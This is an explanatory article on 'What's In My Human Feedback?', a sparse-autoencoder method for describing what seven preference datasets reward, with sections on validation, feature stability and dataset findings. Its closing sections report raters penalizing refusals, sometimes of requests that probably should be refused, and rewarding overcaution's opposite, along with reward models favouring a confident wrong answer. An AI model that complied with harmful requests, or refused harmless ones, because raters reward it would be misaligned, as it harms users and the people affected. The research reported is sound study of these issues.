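# What's In My Human Feedback: a method for describing what preference datasets reward

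## Preference data and the difficulty of knowing what they reward

Preference data record which of two AI responses a person preferred. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect hundreds of thousands of these records and use them to train models to give responses people like. But it is hard to tell exactly what the records reward. A developer may ask for helpfulness and end up rewarding length, confidence or bullet points. "What's In My Human Feedback?" (WIMHF) presents a method that detects how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, describes each difference in plain English and estimates which differences people reward.

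Rajiv Movva, Sewon Min and Emma Pierson of UC Berkeley developed WIMHF with Smitha Milli of FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta. An early version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covered six datasets and appeared at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The preprint, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), followed on 30 October 2025 and covered seven. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) then published the paper under the same title and lists it as an oral presentation (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The ICLR version adds robustness checks, an appendix on limitations, and ablations, which are tests that swap out one part of a method to see whether it matters.

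### From choices to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label marking the preferred one. Movva and colleagues give the example prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response is yes, because a hot dog is meat in a split roll. The other is that it depends on what a person believes. An annotator is anyone whose choice between the responses supplies the label. Most datasets don't record the reason for that choice.

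Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a prompt and response. Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The gap between two scores then translates into a predicted chance that an annotator would choose response A over response B:

Pr(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

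Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared such predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' actual choices and found that reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated.

The next stage is preference fine-tuning. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher-scoring responses. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, training can reinforce any trait that reliably distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, even if no one intended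 it.

Two paragraphs of text differ in dozens of ways, but the label records only which one was chosen. The hot dog responses differ in how definite they are, and probably also in length and tone. A reward model can learn some mixture of these cues that predicts the choice, but the mixture is spread across billions of parameters and the model outputs only a score.

An example from Bai and colleagues shows why a reward model's score is hard to interpret. Their test prompt asked for help understanding US presidential elections. One response admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. The other was long and confident, cited a government website, and wrongly stated that there are 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win (the real figure is 270). Their reward models strongly favoured the wrong answer. Its length, confidence, detail or official-looking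 citation could each explain this preference, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, because the researchers wrote the bad answer by hand and the reward models had trained only on machine-written text.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues start by splitting the making of a preference dataset into three stages. Write p for the prompt, A and B for the responses, and y for the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if the annotator prefers B. The probability of any one record is then

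Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

The first factor is the prompt distribution, or what people ask. The second is the response distribution, or what responses a given prompt produces, usually from language models. The third is the label distribution, or how annotators choose given the prompt and both responses. The formula simplifies by treating records as independent, although earlier choices in a long conversation often shape later responses.

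What's In My Human Feedback distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences, which people tend to conflate. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the paired responses, so the dataset could in principle show whether annotators like it. It depends only on the prompts and responses, so a researcher can list a dataset's measurable preferences before anyone labels the data. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the label. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature may not cause the label, but a model can learn a correlate just as well during training.

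Their example is the contrast between secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference on that axis. Let d be how much more secular response A is than response B, and suppose that the chance of choosing A depends on β × d, where β is how strongly annotators prefer secular responses. If d is zero in every pair, then β × d is zero whatever β is. Annotators who love secular responses and annotators who detest them are then equally likely to choose A, and collecting more labels on such pairs doesn't help. So when a dataset shows no preference about something, the annotators may be indifferent, or the responses in each pair may not have differed on it.

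In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they disagreed widely over which values a chatbot's response should reflect. They then sampled responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses from a single model contained at least one that leaned toward traditional values.

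A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the response distribution. They took the prompts of an existing dataset and had a GPT-4o judge label every pair in favour of one fixed value, such as traditional over secular, so the labels reflected a perfectly consistent preference. When the candidate responses were ordinary independent samples, fine-tuning on the labels barely changed the models, which beat their original versions at close to chance rates. When one model instead wrote its candidates together, with instructions to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the comparison between the two sampling methods still holds because both used that judge.

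### The seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven widely used datasets, which differ considerably in their distributions of responses and labels. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described LMArena, a public voting site, under its original name in *Chatbot Arena*. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site launched in 2023 and later became a separate project. Zhang and colleagues, including Milli, who is also an author of the WIMHF paper, built Community Alignment in response to their own findings. HH-RLHF comes from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record disagreement across cultures. Two more datasets come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) and *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The Reddit data are a version of Stanford Human Preferences,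 a collection of paired comments.

| Dataset | Who or what supplied the labels | How the responses were produced |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website, voting without knowing which models they are comparing | Two models drawn by the site answer the visitor's own prompt |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, choosing one of four responses | A model prompted for deliberately varied responses; in the first turn, three of these plus a default response from Meta's Llama |
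| HH-RLHF | US-based and freelance crowdworkers, picking the more helpful response or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries, rating each response on a slider | Up to four of 21 models in the first turn; afterwards two samples from the top-rated model |
| Reddit | Reddit users, through upvotes | Comments by other Reddit users |
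| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately; WIMHF uses a version that merges the two | Language models |
| Tulu 3 mixture | GPT-4o, rating responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities | Four responses per prompt from a pool of models, some from Tulu's own model |

The phrase "human feedback" describes some datasets better than others. GPT-4o, rather than a person, chose between the responses in the Tulu 3 mixture. People wrote and voted on the Reddit comments, but the voters were not trying to train a model. Movva and colleagues kept only those Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. In HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers who tried to provoke harm deliberately picked the worse response, so the response they rejected counts as the better one.

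Labels also depend on when they were collected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million LMArena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both responses bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The second result is somewhat reassuring for WIMHF, which estimates expressed preferences only from pairs with a winner. However, voters' preferences for particular features, such as formatting, could still change while the ranking of models stays the same.

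Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may decide which response people prefer and WIMHF has little means of detecting it. They removed non-English conversations too, so that they and their outside raters could check the results manually. This second filter excludes 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

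### Choosing the attributes in advance

Before WIMHF, researchers usually studied preference data by thinking of an attribute, measuring it, and testing whether annotators favoured it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) listed ten errors that a response might contain, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors and another rated overall quality. Refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Four of the ten errors, including harmfulness, had no effect on the ratings. These were also the rarest errors, each appearing in under 1% of the responses, so we can't tell from this result whether annotators mind harmful text.

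Hosking and colleagues also suspected that a confident tone misleads people. They used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the response was assertive. The researchers found this effect because they had thought of assertiveness beforehand.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a longer, fixed list of 19 features: two "target" features that developers of HH-RLHF wanted to instil, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text in HH-RLHF had, and a regression estimated how much each one added to a reward model's score. With the other features held equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher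 than harmful text. An earlier version of the reward model, not trained on HH-RLHF, had scored harmless text 0.85 points lower. But SEAL explains the reward model's scores, not the annotators' choices, and the model ranked 26% of the pairs the opposite way from the human label.

Neither study could find an attribute that was missing from its list. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no systematic way to identify spoiler features. A longer list helps only partly, because some of what annotators reward or punish is specific to one dataset and hard to guess, like the aversion to eco-friendly suggestions that WIMHF found in Community Alignment. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) had already dropped the fixed list by prompting a language model to propose principles from the preference pairs. WIMHF instead gets its candidate attributes from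 the numerical structure of the text.

### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's list from response A's gives a list that represents how the two differ. A computer can predict choices from this list fairly well, but a person can't interpret it, because no single number stands for a trait such as politeness or refusal.

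A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites such a list in terms that are easier to interpret. Its encoder converts the list into values for a fixed set of features, and all but a few of those values are then set to zero. Its decoder uses the remaining values to produce an approximation of the original list, and training adjusts both parts to make that approximation as close as possible. Because each pair gets only a handful of active features, the approximation is best when a feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing where the other complies. People can often recognise and name such differences. Most interest in SAEs came from researchers trying to interpret the activity inside language models, which may involve tens of thousands of features. Two responses to the same prompt turn out to differ in far fewer ways. Training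 also uses no labels, so an SAE can show which preferences a dataset can measure before any annotator has made a choice.

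## How the method finds, names and tests features

WIMHF learns the common differences between paired responses, has a language model name them, and then estimates how each one relates to annotators' choices. Its forerunner is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Pierson and three other researchers published in March 2025. In HypotheSAEs, a sparse autoencoder turns each document's embedding into a few active features, a regression selects those that best predict an outcome, and a language model describes the selected features (summarized in Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*). WIMHF applies the same idea to the difference between two responses, but describes the features before using any labels.

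### Learning the differences

Let e_A and e_B be the embeddings of the two responses. WIMHF subtracts one from the other and approximates the result as a sum over 32 features:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction in the embedding space, a list of 1,536 numbers that the SAE learns once for the whole dataset. Each z is the corresponding feature's value for one pair, and most of these values are zero. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each dataset.

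The method uses a type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) called BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of pairs to an average of four per pair. With 32 features, a batch of 100 pairs has 3,200 feature values, so BatchTopK keeps the 400 largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. A pair whose responses differ in many ways might keep seven active features, while a pair with nearly identical responses might keep one. After training, a learned threshold replaces this batch selection, so that new pairs also have about four active features on average.

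Most SAEs replace negative values with zero. Movva and colleagues removed this rule so that a positive value means response A has more of the trait and a negative value means response B does. Under the usual rule, a zero on a refusal feature, for example, could mean that neither response refused or that only B did. The SAE then tended to use two features for a single trait, one for each direction.

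The SAE is also a Matryoshka SAE, which means that its training loss adds the reconstruction error from the first 8 features alone to the error from all 32. The first 8 must therefore give a decent approximation by themselves, which pushes them toward broad differences and leaves finer ones to the other 24.

Thirty-two features seems to be enough for paired responses, though it is a very small number for an SAE. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128. Going from 32 to 128 lowered the share of features that were both distinct and faithfully described from 39.3% to 29.2%, and it didn't improve predictions of the labels. But the smaller SAE misses some detail. On Community Alignment, it found 24 distinct features, while the SAE with 128 found 72, so a researcher looking for rare patterns could reasonably choose the larger size.

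### Describing them

For each feature, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of that feature's values and prompts GPT-5 to describe what distinguishes response A from response B. It does this five times with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. WIMHF instructs GPT-5 to name a trait that response A has, even if that trait is the absence of something, which is why some descriptions sound odd, such as "does not discuss food, cuisine, or cooking-related experiences".

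A description based on five extreme examples may not hold for the rest of the data, so WIMHF tests each candidate on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, reads the description and both responses. It answers +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values:

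fidelity = corr(feature value, model's answer)

A fidelity of 1 means that the answers track the values perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, then discards the feature unless that correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested.

This test is fairly easy to pass, since with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity across the SAE's features was 0.33. A description can be partly right and still miss much of what activates the feature. The test also uses only pairs in which the feature is active, so it doesn't measure how often the description fits pairs that the SAE scored as zero. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are incomplete and recommend reading pairs with a range of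 feature values before drawing conclusions.

### Estimating what annotators reward

The labels enter only at the third step. For each feature, WIMHF fits a logistic regression:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the data. The function σ is the same curve that turns a gap between reward model scores into a probability. WIMHF leaves out ties at this stage, although it uses them to train the SAE. It also rescales z and ℓ so that one unit is one standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in z therefore adds β to the log-odds that the annotator chooses A, which multiplies the odds by e^β. (The paper states that it multiplies the log-odds, which is a slip.)

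WIMHF includes the length term because annotators often favour longer responses, and many other traits are correlated with length. It controls for nothing else, so a feature could predict choices because of something else that tends to accompany it. Xu and colleagues give an example of how a missing control can mislead. Mentions of national parks help predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because parks are a partisan issue.

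Effects per standard deviation are hard to picture, so WIMHF also reports Δwin-rate. It fits another regression in which a simple code replaces z: 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does. Pairs in which the feature is inactive drop out. The result is the average change in the predicted chance of winning, with each pair keeping its own length difference:

Δwin-rate = average of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

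Suppose a feature raises a response's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points, from 50% to 65%. The odds rise from 1 to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and β is the natural logarithm of 1.86, or about 0.62. In the actual data, the starting point is usually below 50% because it is the response's chance of being chosen when the other response has the feature. Movva and colleagues randomly swapped which response counts as A, so the two chances should be roughly symmetric around 50%. A Δwin-rate of +15 points then means that a response wins about 57.5% of the time when it has the feature and 42.5% when the other response does. The difference from a 50% starting point matters more for large effects. A Δwin-rate of −31 points means winning about 34.5% of the time instead of 65.5%, not a fall from 50% to 19%.

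### How much the features explain

If the features capture what annotators care about, they should predict the labels. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression on all the features at once and compared it with a reward model fine-tuned from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

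Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The headline result is that the features achieve, on average, 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, but this figure varies widely across datasets.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full response embeddings | Reward model | SAE features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
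| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The embeddings column comes from a regression on all 1,536 numbers in the difference between the responses' embeddings, so it helps show where predictive information is lost. On PRISM, compressing those numbers into a few features barely lowers performance. On HH-RLHF, compression lowers it by 0.060, but the embeddings already score 0.142 below the reward model, so most of the missing information is lost before the SAE is applied. WIMHF's features leave out most of what makes HH-RLHF's labels predictable, so conclusions about what its annotators want deserve more caution than conclusions about LMArena's voters.

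WIMHF leaves the prompt out of the embedding, which could matter because a refusal may be welcome when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour but annoying when they ask for a cake recipe. Movva and colleagues suggest that the omission often does little harm because responses tend to reveal the request, for example by opening with a mention of a trip to Rome under $1000. To test this, they predicted preference labels from embeddings. Responses alone gave an average AUC of 0.717, adding the prompt gave 0.722, and adding prompt-response interaction terms gave 0.726.

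The interaction terms helped more on HH-RLHF, where they raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. The prompt may matter in ways that these simple terms can't capture, such as whether a response answers the question correctly. An SAE that takes the prompt into account might do better, but the paper leaves this to future work.

A feature can predict an annotator's choice without capturing the reason for it. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their preferences in writing, and WIMHF never uses these explanations, so they provide a separate check. A language model compared 5,000 explanations with the four most active features of the corresponding response pairs. The explanation matched at least one of these features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one annotator liked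 a bike route because the list format made it easier to read, and the top feature for that response was about lists.

However, the comparison ignored direction. Under its instructions, an annotator who enjoyed a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is decent evidence that the SAE picks out things annotators noticed, but it doesn't test whether WIMHF correctly infers the direction of their preferences.

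Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers outside the project to rate 47 features. These were the features, out of the ten strongest predictors from each of five datasets, that remained significant when combined with the others from the same dataset. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right because the researchers saw only WIMHF's best features and none from a rival method.

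A further test swapped the SAE for simpler sources of 32 features and left the naming procedure unchanged. The SAE produced 19.6 features with significant fidelity on average across the seven datasets. Principal components, the directions along which the embedding differences vary most, produced only 4.9. Simply taking the 32 individual embedding numbers with the highest variance produced 12.7. (The paper's full lists contain 160 such features, or about 23 per dataset, so the comparison may come from a separate run.)

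The SAE does clearly better, but 12.7 is high for raw embedding numbers, which nobody expects to be meaningful. This suggests the naming procedure can find a passable description for quite crude features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in SAEs trained on the internal activity of language models. SAEs with parts fixed at random values, or held close to their random starting point, scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

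Good descriptions alone are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything real. The label predictions and the annotators' explanations also support WIMHF, but a partly random SAE would have been a tougher comparison than principal components.

### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI) has the same goal but a more direct method. It gives a language model individual pairs with their labels and prompts it for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar proposals by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and ICAI discards those that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. The best of the principles left form a "constitution" that a language model can use to predict further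 choices.

ICAI needs very little data. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the labels of a human-annotated dataset, so that the worse response counted as preferred. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, a language model agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without it. But because ICAI starts from annotators' choices, it can describe only expressed preferences, not measurable ones.

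Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets and tested which ones significantly predicted the labels. Each method's ten features went into a single regression with length, so near-duplicates counted against the method. WIMHF had 43 significant features out of 50 and ICAI had 28. When both methods' features went into the same regression, the totals fell to 34 and 21. In these joint regressions, WIMHF had more significant features on Community Alignment (7 to 1), but ICAI had more on PKU-SafeRLHF (8 to 4).

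WIMHF measures its features with graded values from the SAE, while ICAI uses a language model to judge which response better fits a principle. Some of WIMHF's lead could come from this difference rather than from features that better describe what annotators like.

The paper calls the methods complementary, partly because each still had significant features when the other's were included. ICAI tended to produce general principles, such as answering the question directly with specifics, while WIMHF's features were more specific to each dataset. ICAI also missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe responses and for Markdown formatting.

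### Whether another run would find the same features

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a "seed", and different seeds can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data with different seeds and counted how many features had a close counterpart in the other run. Only 30% did for an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3 8B. Smaller SAEs overlapped more, which is encouraging for WIMHF because its SAE is small. But SAEs that keep only the largest values, as WIMHF's does, overlapped less than an older design.

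Later work makes this look less worrying. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the internal activity of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable features often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them barely worsened the reconstruction. As a group, they also covered much the same region of the space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region into features differently each time. BatchTopK did no better or worse than the ordinary version, which limits the active features for each input separately.

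The evidence closest to WIMHF's setting is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, for which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a counterpart in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The most common features were the most likely to persist, which is encouraging for a small SAE meant to catch common differences. However, these comparisons varied the size of the SAE and the training data, not the seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also helped develop HypotheSAEs, so they aren't entirely disinterested.

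The amount of data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For one BatchTopK SAE, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though its reconstructions were already nearly as good with 5 million. A preference dataset gives WIMHF only one embedding difference per pair of responses, which is very little data by this standard, but WIMHF has only 32 features to learn, not thousands.

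Movva and colleagues checked the stability of their features only on HH-RLHF. They trained a second SAE with a different seed and, separately, repeated the pipeline with a different embedding model, ModernBERT. Each time, they matched the features with the most similar descriptions and printed five example pairs. Some pairs are nearly identical, such as two features for asking clarifying questions instead of giving information. Others match less closely, such as a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act and one for responding briefly without details.

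What's In My Human Feedback concludes that features generally have a close counterpart in the other run, but it doesn't report how many do. Every feature has a nearest match, however poor, so five examples can't show that close matches are typical. The broad themes probably recur, since refusals and clarifying questions appear in all the HH-RLHF runs. A developer who plans to act on a particular feature should still retrain the SAE with several seeds and check whether that feature reappears.

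An independent team could answer this more convincingly, and the code for WIMHF is public. A brief search found no independent re-run of the pipeline as of early December 2026. The closest work it found was *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which also uses an SAE and embeddings of preference pairs, and draws on PRISM and Community Alignment.

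## What the seven datasets reward

### What each dataset can measure

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start a conversation with a language model about values, but the two datasets can measure quite different preferences. In PRISM, paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. On abortion, for example, one model may give substantive information while another declines to discuss it. Three of PRISM's 23 features are about whether a response mentions being an AI. In Community Alignment, responses differ mainly in content, such as whether they emphasize luxury, sustainability, time management or community ties, and none of the dataset's 31 features is about refusing.

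Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods explain this. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models at a high temperature, which makes word choices more random. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to express diverse values. This explanation fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which models learned far more about a value when the candidate responses came from such a prompt. But the two datasets also differ in their annotators and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sampling.

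The models in Community Alignment may sometimes refuse requests, but too rarely for any of the SAE's 32 features to capture refusal. A developer would therefore learn little from this dataset about how people feel about refusals.

### Shared and conflicting preferences

Of the 160 features that passed WIMHF's fidelity test, 98 predict annotators' choices. The proportion ranges from 7 of 22 in LMArena to 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, so even effects of about three percentage points can be statistically significant there.

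Annotators in most of the datasets favour direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, a direct answer with practical suggestions has a Δwin-rate of +36 points, and using prose instead of a list has one of −48. LMArena voters favour headings, lists and bold text (+19). Earlier studies found similar preferences, so these results are a useful check that WIMHF works. In PRISM, however, giving a single high-level response without lists has a Δwin-rate of +5.

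Most other preferences are specific to one dataset and hard to compare, because each SAE learned its own features and a feature from Reddit may have no exact counterpart in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 fairly general features and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. It scored each pair +1, −1 or 0, as in the fidelity test, and these scores replaced the SAE's values in the Δwin-rate calculation. The comparison leaves out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

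Several preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favour an informal, expressive tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is an aversion to it. Reddit users reward a critical stance that emphasizes harms, but Community Alignment's annotators penalize it. Where the datasets disagree, Reddit and LMArena tend to share one preference, while HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment tend to share the opposite one.

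We can't tell from these results how common such conflicts are, because Movva and colleagues picked features that looked interesting. A change of sign also doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators have different tastes. A person wrote the Reddit joke for a forum where people enjoy jokes, while a fairly weak language model wrote the HH-RLHF joke for someone who may have wanted help. GPT-5 mini counts both as flippant jokes, whether or not they are funny.

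### Attitudes to refusal

The conflict that matters most for safety is over refusals. The table lists the most relevant features from five of the datasets.

| Dataset | What the response does | Δwin-rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
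| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

LMArena voters vote against refusals, while the labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF reward refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o's labels in Tulu 3 lean toward compliance. That effect is probably significant, since 15 of Tulu's 19 features are significant and six have smaller effects than this one, but it is the least certain figure in the table.

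Plain refusal was not one of the 12 features that GPT-5 mini compared across datasets. The figures above come from separate SAEs, whose feature descriptions cover different kinds of request. The annotators' tasks also differed. Annotators judged harm for PKU-SafeRLHF and part of HH-RLHF, while LMArena voters pick the response they prefer. The same person could plausibly vote against a refusal on LMArena and mark the compliant response as more harmful when annotating for PKU-SafeRLHF.

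PRISM's annotators seem to want the model to engage. Giving an informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement has a Δwin-rate of +44, the largest in that dataset. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators want a response with the right amount of balance, since they dislike both silence and firm opinions. This is plausible, but the full list of features is less consistent. A feature described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone has a Δwin-rate of −8, while one described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions has +5. These descriptions are almost the same but the effects are opposite, so at least one description must omit something that annotators care about.

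Movva and colleagues read LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and found that the refusal was usually justified. In the examples they print, the prompt requested fiction with sexual, crude or macabre themes, one model wrote it, the other declined, and the voter chose the fiction. A separate feature, avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions, has a Δwin-rate of −14. That effect didn't change when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so voters seem to like the sexual content itself, not just dislike refusals. However, a third feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, has a Δwin-rate of only +1, which is hard to reconcile with the other two.

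The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, but the removed pairs made up 8.8% of the dataset, so the feature must also respond to milder differences, such as one answer being more reluctant than the other. The −31 points are an average over all these pairs, and the printed examples are among the most extreme.

### Other evidence on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated ethical refusals from technical ones, which WIMHF's feature doesn't do. An ethical refusal cites safety, legality or appropriateness, or declines on those grounds, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. Pasch labelled 3,500 LMArena responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which reached 88% accuracy. He applied it to both responses in 49,938 single-turn comparisons.

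Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16%, and normal answers 36%, with ties making up much of the rest. After controlling for the competing models, response length and similarity to the prompt, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 points and a technical one by about 21. Excluding ties, as WIMHF does, ethical refusals won roughly 14% of comparisons. WIMHF's −31 points implies a much higher win rate, about 34.5%, as we'd expect if WIMHF's feature mixes outright ethical refusals with technical ones and mere reluctance.

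Pasch also gives evidence that some of these votes are not unsafe. He ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and voters can reasonably object when a model refuses to tell a harmless joke. Refusals won somewhat more often when the prompt was flagged (11%) than when it was not (7%). But even when the tool flagged a request as illicit, the refusal won 15% of the time and lost 34%. So voters object partly to overcaution, but they also vote against refusing requests that a model probably should refuse.

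Zeng, Wang and colleagues found the same problem with a different method in *EvalTree* (2025). They sorted prompts into a tree of the abilities they require and ranked models separately on each branch. On one branch of LMArena's prompts, nominally about inclusive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of its prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. The agreement is more convincing because *EvalTree* started from the prompts, whereas Pasch and WIMHF started from features of the responses.

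Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to model both which response users choose and whether they make a risky request at all. They found that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Imposing the same moderation rules on every model could therefore concentrate the market further. In their model, moderation policies also partly determine which prompts users write. If people make fewer risky requests when they expect a refusal, a dataset's prompts will depend on how often its models refuse.

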